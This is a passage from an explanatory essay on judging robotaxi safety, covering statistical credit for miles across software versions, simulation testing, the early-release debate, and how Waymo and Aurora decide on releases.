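The formulas assume that the same system drives all the miles, but developers keep changing the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* analyses 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. The reports cover three main software versions and an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, an average of under 40 million miles per version.

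*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only if the software version the claim is about drove them. Under this strict rule, a fleet driving at Waymo's pace would have to freeze its software for more than two years to accumulate 275 million miles, and would keep driving with faults its engineers already knew how to fix. Counting every old mile in full seems worse, because a developer could retrain its whole driving model and keep the old one's safety record.

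Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out a compromise using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a stated degree of belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose that design checks and simulations leave the assessor 90 percent sure that a system is a hundred times safer than human drivers. For the other 10 percent, the method makes the least favourable assumption, which here is that the system is very slightly worse than human drivers and so is hard to detect. The odds in the system's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Moving the odds that far takes about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts only 10 percent sure needs 476 million miles.

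Suppose the developer replaces the software after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, the new version needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if the assessor is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million the old version needed when it had no driving record, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the old version. For the new one, the assessor can rely only on an 80 percent belief that it is at least as good, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 20 percent. An assessor who could check the new design as thoroughly as the old one might do better to start the assessment again.

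The same mathematics applies when a car moves to a new city or the weather changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered an unchanged car that drives in one city through the winter and then the summer. In their numerical example, if the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter evidence applies to summer.

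These results depend heavily on beliefs that are hard to check. Lowering confidence in the new software from 99 to 80 percent raises the requirement ninefold, so a developer that wants to release will be tempted to claim 99 percent. Still, it seems right that old miles should count for a lot after a small repair that leaves the rest of the software alone, and for much less after engineers retrain the driving model or a service moves from Phoenix to a city with snow. A crash rate that stays low through many releases is also some evidence that the developer tests its changes well, though the next release could still be unsafe.

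### Simulation that oversamples danger

Developers can accumulate miles much faster in simulation than on roads. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. If a simulated mile were as good evidence of safety as a real one, that would be enough for the 275-million-mile test 36 times over. But a simulator can only produce events that its model of the world allows, and almost all the driving in a realistic simulation is uneventful.

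TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, addresses the wasted time. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) first model ordinary traffic on recordings of human driving, including the mistakes people make. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Michigan group models these mistakes. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and the researchers adjust the chances of such mistakes until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash statistics.

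The simulator then looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres much more frequent than in real traffic and gives each resulting crash a correspondingly smaller weight.

Suppose one overtaking driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously, and the simulator raises this to one in 10. Each crash that follows a dangerous cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 10,000 simulated overtakings, about 1,000 drivers will cut in dangerously. If the car crashes in 50 of these cases, the weighted total is 0.05 crashes, or 5 per million overtakings. Ordinary simulation would produce about one dangerous cut-in over the same 10,000 and most likely no crash. Sun and colleagues claim that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

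In about 6,000 test runs, Autoware Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. In one crash, the car braked to a complete stop when a vehicle cut in front of it, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. A test that only checked whether the car avoided hitting the vehicle that cut in would have counted this run as a success.

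The weighting is mathematically sound, but it corrects only for how often the simulator produces an event. If the simulator never produces an event, such as a driver waving another through or a mattress lying on the road, no weight can account for it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found that neither scenario tests nor driven miles always work better, and argued that claims from simulation need a formal statistical link to results on real roads.

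### The Michigan driving test

The Michigan group has also published two papers on a safety assessment that an outside tester could run without access to a developer's software. One part of the assessment resembles a driving test with set exercises, and the other uses TeraSim to put the car through whole trips in traffic.

The researchers chose 14 skills for the exercises, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. For the cut-in exercise, they extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic and ranked them by how hard the car behind would have to brake. They left out cases that were trivial or impossible to survive, concentrated on the difficult ones, and ran each case three times. A system that collides even once fails that skill.

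Autoware passed 6 of the 14, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit 79 percent of those who crossed elsewhere. In the traffic test, it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The TeraSim paper reports 2,000 times the human rate, but more than half of the difference comes from the higher human benchmark in Part II (3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86). Both papers report 936 hours of computing, so the two results may not be independent.

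The traffic test was good at finding faults. For example, Autoware sometimes got stuck at a small roundabout after replanning its path around an entering vehicle. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The first part of the assessment certifies a skill from a few dozen cases, which assumes that a system that passes one case will also pass very similar ones. The roundabout fault is evidence against this assumption, because a small change in position was enough to make the software fail. The types of crash covered by the 14 exercises also make up only 63.3 percent of those reported in the surrounding county. Kalra made a broader objection in 2017, when she told Congress that a licence-style road test could demonstrate a driverless car's basic skills but not its safety.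 Examiners can pass a human after half an hour because they already know a lot about how people behave outside the test, and they know much less about software.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a closed track, using a dummy vehicle and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The car passed all ten cases. By the failure-free formula, ten successes in randomly chosen cases are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. They meant the trial only to show that such track tests are feasible.

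In the Autoware tests, the researchers gave the software the true positions of all surrounding objects instead of making it find them with its own sensors. The tests could therefore reveal errors in decisions but not in perception. They would have missed the labelling fault in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

Autoware was also too easy a test of the statistical method. It crashed 3 times per 1,000 miles, so about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would have measured its crash rate to within 20 percent. Oversampling is meant for systems that crash about as rarely as people do, where ordinary driving takes too long. But to check the simulator's estimate for such a system, somebody would have to compare it with the system's crash rate on real roads, which takes about 51 million miles to measure to within 20 percent.

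## The case for releasing early and the case for waiting

Most of the evidence about deaths can only come from cars that already carry the public, so developers and regulators have to decide on release before anyone can show how safe the cars are. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. Advocates of early release argue that a system only slightly safer than those drivers would save some of these people as soon as it took over some of the driving. Automated systems also improve through use, so one released early should become very safe sooner. Advocates conclude that more people would die if developers waited for a nearly perfect car.

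Nobody in this debate disputes the deaths, but critics dispute almost everything that follows from them.

### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a second RAND report, makes the best-known version of the argument. It compares letting consumers use automated cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

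*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* describes a model that calculates each year's road deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how fast automated cars spread, how much extra driving they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and how much safer human-driven cars become in the meantime.

Kalra and Groves compared early release with waiting in 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the short run under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some scenarios it led to over half a million more deaths.

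RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) includes scenarios for releasing early and for waiting. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and take 40 years to reach 80 percent of all miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers are less wary, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

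Faster learning explains only part of that gap, because the early cars become nearly perfect just five years before the late ones go on sale. The early cars also start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner, which matters because households replace their cars slowly. A robotaxi company can expand without waiting for households to buy new cars, so a late start might lead to fewer extra deaths than in the model.

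The model works out what follows from the user's guesses about how fast automated cars will improve and spread. It does not predict them, so its 500 scenarios should not be counted as 500 pieces of evidence. It also assumes that cars released early are in fact 10 percent safer on the day they go on sale. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could roughly match early release if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and stated that he had no influence on the report.

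### A ten-year example

Suppose automated cars could take over about 10 billion miles a year, on which human drivers now cause 120 deaths. One developer releases a system that is 10 percent safer than human drivers and improves it by 10 percentage points a year, up to 90 percent. Another waits five years, then releases a system that is 75 percent safer and does not improve. The table also covers cases where the early system improves more slowly or is at first more dangerous than human drivers.

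| Policy | Lives saved, years 1–5 | Lives saved, years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 10 percent safer, gain 10 points a year | 180 | 468 | 648 |
| Release at 10 percent safer, gain 5 points a year | 120 | 270 | 390 |
| Release at 20 percent more dangerous, gain 10 points a year | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Wait five years, release at 75 percent safer | 0 | 450 | 450 |

Early release saves 198 more lives than waiting if the system gains 10 points a year, but 60 fewer if it gains only 5. The two policies save the same number of lives at about 6 points a year. Which policy is better therefore depends on how much the developer learns from deployment.

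The choice depends on how much the developer learns from deployment compared with private testing. To get from 10 to 75 percent safer in five years, a developer that waits must gain 13 points a year from private testing alone. If a developer that releases early runs the same tests alongside its service and gains the same 13 points a year, it saves 216 lives in the first five years and at least as many as its rival after that. Waiting is better only if the early release goes wrong in some way. Running a service might take up engineers' time and slow development, the system might be less safe than the developer believed, or one bad crash might end the programme.

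### What developers can learn without releasing

RAND argued in 2017 that small test fleets with safety drivers accumulate miles too slowly. Elon Musk had made a similar point in Tesla's second "master plan" in 2016. He expected regulators worldwide to want something like 6 billion miles before they approved full self-driving, and wrote that Tesla's cars were gathering just over 3 million a day. At that pace, it would take about five and a half years. But Tesla gathered those miles from customers' cars with a human responsible for the driving, so a company can collect a great deal of experience before it removes the driver.

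Cost limits how far supervised testing can go. Waymo has driven at least 200 million autonomous miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour and a wage of $30 an hour, covering that distance with safety drivers would take 8 million hours and cost $240 million, which a rich company could afford. At the same rates, supervising the 10 billion miles a year in the example would cost $12 billion a year. Large-scale supervised testing can therefore find faults that occur every few million miles, but it is too expensive a way to measure a death rate.

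Developers may be able to find many of the remaining faults without a huge fleet. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan group behind the driving test, estimates that around 95 percent of disengagements and accidents happen in situations that are routine for humans. This weakens the case for learning through release only somewhat, because faults in routine situations can still depend on specific conditions. Autoware got stuck at a roundabout, which is routine for a person, only when another vehicle was in a particular position.

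Some faults also do little harm while a safety driver is in the car. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Safety drivers would have taken over and driven on. Developers clearly learn things from a driverless service that they would otherwise miss, but Kalra and Groves had to assume how much they learn, because their model takes the rate of improvement as an input.

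Testing with a safety driver isn't harmless either. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had one.

### Whether the car is safer on the day of release

A 10 percent safety advantage is far too small to detect before release, since detecting it would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20 percent advantage. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) discusses how a developer could decide before deployment that its car will have a "positive risk balance", meaning that it will be safer than a human-driven car.

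If the developer in the example is mistaken and its system is 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers, releasing early causes 36 extra deaths over the first two years. Later improvements don't make up for those deaths until the end of the fifth year, and early release saves 300 lives over the decade, compared with 450 from waiting. But waiting only helps if the developer uses the time to find its mistake. If its tests still overstate safety by 30 percentage points after five years, the system it thinks is 75 percent safer than human drivers is only 45 percent safer, and waiting saves 270 lives.

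"Safer than the average human" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the average includes the drunk drivers whose crashes account for 30 percent of US road deaths. If those drivers cover only a tiny share of the miles, everyone else's death rate per mile is about 70 percent of the average. A car that is 10 percent safer than average would then be nearly 30 percent more dangerous than the average sober driver. It would save lives if it replaced people driving home from bars, but would increase deaths if it mostly replaced sober taxi drivers.

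The safety of the average human driver also changes. By NHTSA's figures, a car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver in 2024 would have been less than 3 percent safer than the average in 2025.

Musk's moral argument for release rests on the same premise. He wrote in 2016 that Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone "when used correctly", so it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability. His evidence was that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice the 89 million miles that Americans then drove per death. That is about 180 million miles, but a fleet would need to drive about 275 million without a death to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. By specifying "when used correctly", Musk also excluded drivers who misuse Autopilot, although the national death rate includes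 deaths caused by driver misuse of any kind.

Tesla planned to keep calling Autopilot "beta" until it was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*. Musk said the label was meant to reduce complacency.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon and one of the industry's most persistent critics, told Congress that features that need a supervising driver are a convenience and do not contribute to safety. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023) credits the documented safety gains to other technology in the same cars. Musk is surely right that bad press is a poor reason to withhold something that saves lives, but his principle doesn't help a developer that doesn't know whether its system saves lives.

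### The comparison with a clinical trial

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, had much better evidence than Musk when he called expanding driverless cars quickly a "public health imperative". He compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the data "almost looks too good to be true".

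Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* also presents the case for waiting, made by an author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence*, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths and injuries as self-driving tests have. He adds that a drug company could not defend itself by pointing out that cancer patients would have died anyway.

But doctors compare deaths among treated patients in a cancer trial with deaths among the other patients, and don't stop the trial merely because some die. Slotkin wants to make the same comparison, and his argument is the stronger one here.

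His analogy with drug trials has other weaknesses. Patients agree to join a trial, and researchers normally assign them to treatments at random. The drug stays the same throughout, and people independent of the manufacturer usually monitor the results. Waymo, by contrast, chooses its own streets, changes its software often and decides what data to release. Liu told Zipper that he had seen promising numbers from developers but no raw data and no unbiased, transparent analysis. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" on their safety record after each major update, since a new version might be much worse. Just as a trial of one drug doesn't show that another is safe, Waymo's record is little evidence of how safe another company's robotaxis are.

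### People who never agreed to the risk

Koopman's main ethical complaint is that developers impose the risk of testing on vulnerable people. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi, unlike a passenger who chooses to get in, has no say in taking that risk. In slides from a talk, Koopman (2024) objected that companies offer long-term hopes of safety in return for real short-term risk.

One reply to the objection that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with autonomous cars is that they never agreed to share it with teenage drivers either. This reply is strong if the car is already safer for pedestrians than the driver it replaces, because they then benefit from the release. It is weak if the car is more dangerous now and the developer promises that it will save other people later, because anyone it kills in its first year won't benefit from later improvements.

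Automated cars could also reduce total deaths while killing more people in one group of road users. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would double. Koopman and Widen (2024) call this risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, and argue that developers must avoid it even when total risk falls.

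Robotaxis might shift risk in this direction simply because they are often empty. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger, so he would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. Such a fleet would have fewer deaths per mile even if it drove no better than people, but the reduction would not benefit pedestrians.

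Koopman and Widen also want developers to rule out negligent driving by the computer, whatever its average safety record. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape blame by pointing to a good record. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls avoiding an increase in net harm "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement.

These are good reasons to track pedestrian deaths separately and fix negligent behaviour quickly, but they seem weaker as reasons to keep a car off the road altogether. In the city above, banning the automated cars would save 20 pedestrians a year, but 70 more vehicle occupants would die. Most people would probably try to make the cars safer around pedestrians before accepting either outcome.

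### A crash that turns the public against the cars

In their report, Kalra and Groves suggested that autonomous vehicles should have to be more than slightly safer than human drivers, but would not have to be close to perfect. They did not conclude that 10 percent safer was good enough in practice. Groves thought society might tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people, and Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than anything else.

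In the ten-year example, if a backlash to a crash at the end of the third year led to a complete ban for the other seven, early release would save only 72 lives instead of 648. Assuming that waiting carries no such risk, it becomes the better choice once the chance of a ban exceeds roughly 34 percent. That is a high threshold, and a seven-year ban on every company is an extreme assumption. When Cruise withdrew its robotaxis after a crash in 2023, Waymo kept operating.

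The evidence on public tolerance is mixed. According to RAND, studies show that people have little patience with mistakes by machines. But Zipper reports that many San Franciscans pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver, which suggests that at least some people accept the risk once they have seen the service. These people are passengers, though, so they benefit from taking the risk. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reported that in New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani let Waymo's testing permit expire and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services outside the city. Such disputes also reflect fears for taxi drivers' jobs, so they are a poor measure of how people feel about machine error. Schneier expects the double standard to change as people get more experience of accidents caused by AI.

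### Cheaper ways to save the same lives

Zipper argues that even a very safe robotaxi may be a poor way to spend money and political effort on road safety. He prefers devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on oversized SUVs, protected bike lanes and more traffic cameras. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a cyclist or pedestrian death. The New Republic adds automatic emergency braking and devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. These would also take a long time to have an effect, because safety rules apply only to new cars. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told the magazine that such features would probably need 25 years to spread through the fleet.

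Zipper accepts that a city can build bike lanes and license robotaxis in the same year, but cheaper measures still change the comparison between releasing early and waiting. Suppose better braking and speed control cut the example's 120 annual deaths to 96 from the start, while the automated system performs as before. In its first year, the system would cause 108 deaths, 12 more than the human drivers it replaced would have caused. Over the decade, early release would save 408 lives and waiting would save 330, so the advantage of early release would shrink from 198 lives to 78.

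Extra driving has a similar effect. People may take more and longer trips when they don't have to drive, and robotaxis cover many miles with nobody inside. Zipper calculates that if automated cars were 20 percent safer per mile but total driving grew by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent. A car that is 10 percent safer per mile loses its whole safety benefit if driving grows by about 11 percent, while a car that is 90 percent safer would lose it only if driving grew tenfold. So extra driving is mainly a problem for systems released early. RAND's model lets users include extra driving.

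### The size of the first release

In early 2026, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, together still had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis among 285 million registered vehicles in the United States, by The New Republic's count. Human drivers would average between two and three deaths over 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had driven by then. Over that distance, a fleet 10 percent safer than human drivers would have prevented about a quarter of a death, and a fleet 20 percent more dangerous would have caused about half an additional death.

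At this scale, delay causes few deaths directly, so Musk's and Slotkin's arguments for urgency have to rest on what a small fleet makes possible later. The case against a small release is also weaker, because even a bad system would probably do limited harm before its developer could correct it. But in a fleet that drives 10 billion miles a year, the 20 percent error would cause 24 deaths in the first year. A developer can therefore accept more uncertainty about its first hundred cars than about its next hundred thousand, as long as it is willing to stop expanding if the evidence turns bad. Even with a small fleet, though, one shocking crash is enough to cause a backlash.

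## How robustness-focused developers build, test and release

Waymo puts a new version of its software through a long internal review, whose criteria it published in 2025. It then caps the miles its fleet may drive with that version, which limits the harm an unexpected fault can do before engineers find it. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, also bases its releases on a safety case. Tesla and some newer companies think that better AI and more data make much of this caution unnecessary.

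### Backups, sensors and maps

A driverless car must be able to pull over without a driver's help when a part fails. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo therefore orders vehicles with duplicate brake and steering actuators (the devices that turn a computer's commands into movement) and designs its onboard computers to tolerate faults.

A backup system adds much less safety if it can fail for the same reason as the original. Suppose a braking system fails once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 200 million miles will have about 20 such failures. If each car has a second, independent system and stops within a mile of the first failure, both will fail before it stops only about once in 100 trillion miles. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of parts, they will fail together about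 once in 10 billion miles.

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail for the same reason. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shapes and distances, cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps as one more input. With a junction's layout already mapped, a car can devote more of its computing to whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

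Waymo also restricts where its cars drive. When it prepared driverless service for San Francisco and central Phoenix in 2022, it excluded tunnels, roundabouts and roads with speed limits above 30 miles per hour. Its older service in the Phoenix suburbs allowed tunnels, roundabouts and speed limits up to 45. The new areas were harder to drive in, with eight to nine times as many pedestrians.

These practices slow expansion. Waymo has to map a city before it carries passengers there, and a new set of sensors or a new vehicle model can require extra reviews.

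### From new code to a release candidate

A change to Waymo's software often starts with a mistake on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic, which searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better responses to the same situations, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. The simulated traffic has to react to the car, because in a replay of a recording the driver behind would carry on as before even if the new software braked.

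Waymo then defines a release candidate, a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a stated use and area. To estimate how the candidate would perform without a safety driver, its engineers run it on logs of past driving, which covers a lot of distance cheaply. They also test it on public roads with safety drivers, and whenever a driver takes over, they simulate what would have happened if the driver had not.

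If a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, a simulation may show that the software would have braked half a second later and still avoided hitting him. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the cyclist would have reacted, and Waymo acknowledged in 2020 that these were uncertain.

### The attentive model driver

One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a simulated human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real person drives this well all the time, because everybody sometimes looks away. The Waymo researchers based the model's response time on recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. In simulations of real fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury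 by 84 percent when it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

The software and the model driver face the same emergencies, all started by other road users. Waymo tests the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, though a real driver would have to choose one. Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model, so good results with cut-ins can't offset bad ones with pedestrians. The software must also match the model across all conflicts with vehicles and, separately, across all those with pedestrians and cyclists, where Waymo gives the model a faster response.

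For San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Its engineers added some for dense streets, such as a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. To check the simulator, they repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins, which the car hits if the software fails to stop it. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track.

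The software passed, but a separate check found gaps in the scenario library. The team reviewed 419 simulated collisions that would have followed takeovers by safety drivers, and 106 were of kinds missing from the library. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway unexpectedly. Waymo added the missing kinds. Still, about a quarter is a lot to be missing from a library built from crash databases and years of driving, and this kind of check can find only situations that the test cars encounter.

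The test also covers only situations in which other people make mistakes and all of the car's sensors work. Waymo needs other evidence that the car won't run a red light or mishandle a broken lidar.

### Twelve criteria and a Safety Board

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria by which Waymo judges a release. The title comes from the industry's usual definition of safety. No vehicle is free of risk, so the developer has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The paper omits Waymo's numerical targets, so the last column below describes the kind of result that would count against a release.

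| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What counts against release |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Hazards above the risk target, or unfinished analysis |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and what harm it could do | A serious weakness that nobody has dealt with |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Failed requirements with more than "very low" risk |
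| Collision avoidance | Emergencies started by other road users | Worse results than the model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | A poor comparison with human drivers or earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Rates above target, for example near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and monitored driving | Scores below the minimum |
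| Vulnerable road users | Results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Results short of the targets |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear | Poor performance, or gaps in coverage |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | Bugs without a resolution |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour | Risks still open after their deadline |
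| Field safety | Problems with cars already in service | A problem serious enough to suspend service |

An employee responsible for each test method reports the results and recommends targets. A committee of senior technical and management staff combines the reports into a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, approves the targets before each evaluation and makes the final decision.

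Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) that missing a target delays approval. Waymo does not add the results for its twelve criteria into a score, and no criterion automatically outranks the rest. In their 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a whole deployment and restricted one already under way, but they don't describe the events.

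Release decisions can depend heavily on judgement, as a case from San Francisco shows. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous release. The engineers found that it braked early and hard where the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. They considered the new behaviour more cautious, and the results for that group of scenarios still met the criterion, so they did no further testing. That seems reasonable, but an outsider who saw only the collision counts might have stopped the release.

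### From approval to the street

The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude denser fog from the operating domain, install the new version on a few cars at a time, and cap the fleet's total mileage. It can also allow fewer miles in a city where the engineers are less sure of the weather.

Waymo does its most detailed review when it removes the safety driver. By September 2020, just before it opened driverless rides to the public, Waymo had driven over 20 million autonomous miles, but only 74,000 of them without a safety driver. Those 74,000 miles are about a quarter of the distance an average vehicle covers between police-reported crashes. Waymo therefore had to base its decision almost entirely on supervised driving and simulation.

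Driverless trips with only employees aboard, the usual step before public service, help mainly by exposing obvious faults.

Waymo compares each release's record in service with the predictions. Engineers are on call at all hours and can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

### What the standards leave to the company

Waymo's process draws on two voluntary standards. UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, covers SAE Levels 3 to 5 and is built around the safety case. It does not prescribe how to design or test the system. ISO 21448 concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a working camera that can't distinguish a dark coat from asphalt. The developer has to look for such hazards and, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes, set criteria for acceptable risk.

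Neither standard sets a level of acceptable risk. UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as "sufficient to achieve the overall item risk as determined in the safety case", as quoted by Favarò and colleagues in 2023. Because the company writes the safety case, one developer could aim for no more than one serious crash every million miles and another for no more than one every 10 million, and both could follow the standard.

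Some government rules use human driving as the baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the acceptance criteria in the UN and EU rules are weakly defined. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

### When the company judges its own evidence

Waymo sets the targets, runs the simulator, writes the safety case and approves the release, and it can expand only if releases go ahead. To reduce bias, certified safety experts write the safety case separately from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks their work. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's safety researchers, describes a way to assess whether the evidence supports each claim. But the reviewers all work inside Waymo. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that critics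 see safety cases as prone to confirmation bias, because a company can gather favourable evidence after it has reached its conclusion.

Waymo chooses the response time of its model driver, and that choice can determine whether its software does better or worse than the model. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, and it brakes as hard as in the earlier examples. A model driver that responds in 1.2 seconds stops a metre short of her, while one that responds in 1.7 seconds hits her at about 20 miles per hour. Software that responds in 1.5 seconds hits her at about 14 miles per hour, so it does worse than the first model driver and better than the second. Waymo says it keeps tightening its targets, but without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

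Waymo has good reason to be strict, since one shocking crash could harm it far more than a delayed release would. However, that incentive doesn't help with a danger its executives have underestimated. Outsiders can use crash statistics to check a release's safety, but only after the public has been exposed to it.

It would help if Waymo published its targets before each review and let an outside assessor see the results. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US Department of Transportation that regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases.

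### Aurora and the observer in the cab

An outside company intervened in Aurora's driverless truck program after Aurora had decided to launch. Aurora, whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, once ran Google's self-driving project, had planned to haul freight without anyone aboard by the end of 2024. That October it postponed the launch to April 2025, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*.

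Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston around the start of May. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Trucking Dive reports that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts.

Aurora agreed, although it maintained that its trucks could drive safely without an observer. In Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations*, Urmson wrote that the software, not the observer, would still do everything, including pulling over. He cited more than 6,000 driverless miles, which is very little evidence about crashes. Paccar was probably a more sceptical judge than Aurora, since it presumably had less to gain from the launch date and its own trucks were involved. However, its stated concern was the parts rather than the driving.

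By January 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered 250,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to its system, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*. An average US vehicle would have roughly a 44 percent chance of covering that distance without any police-reported crash, whoever caused it, so this record isn't enough to tell whether the trucks are very safe or about average.

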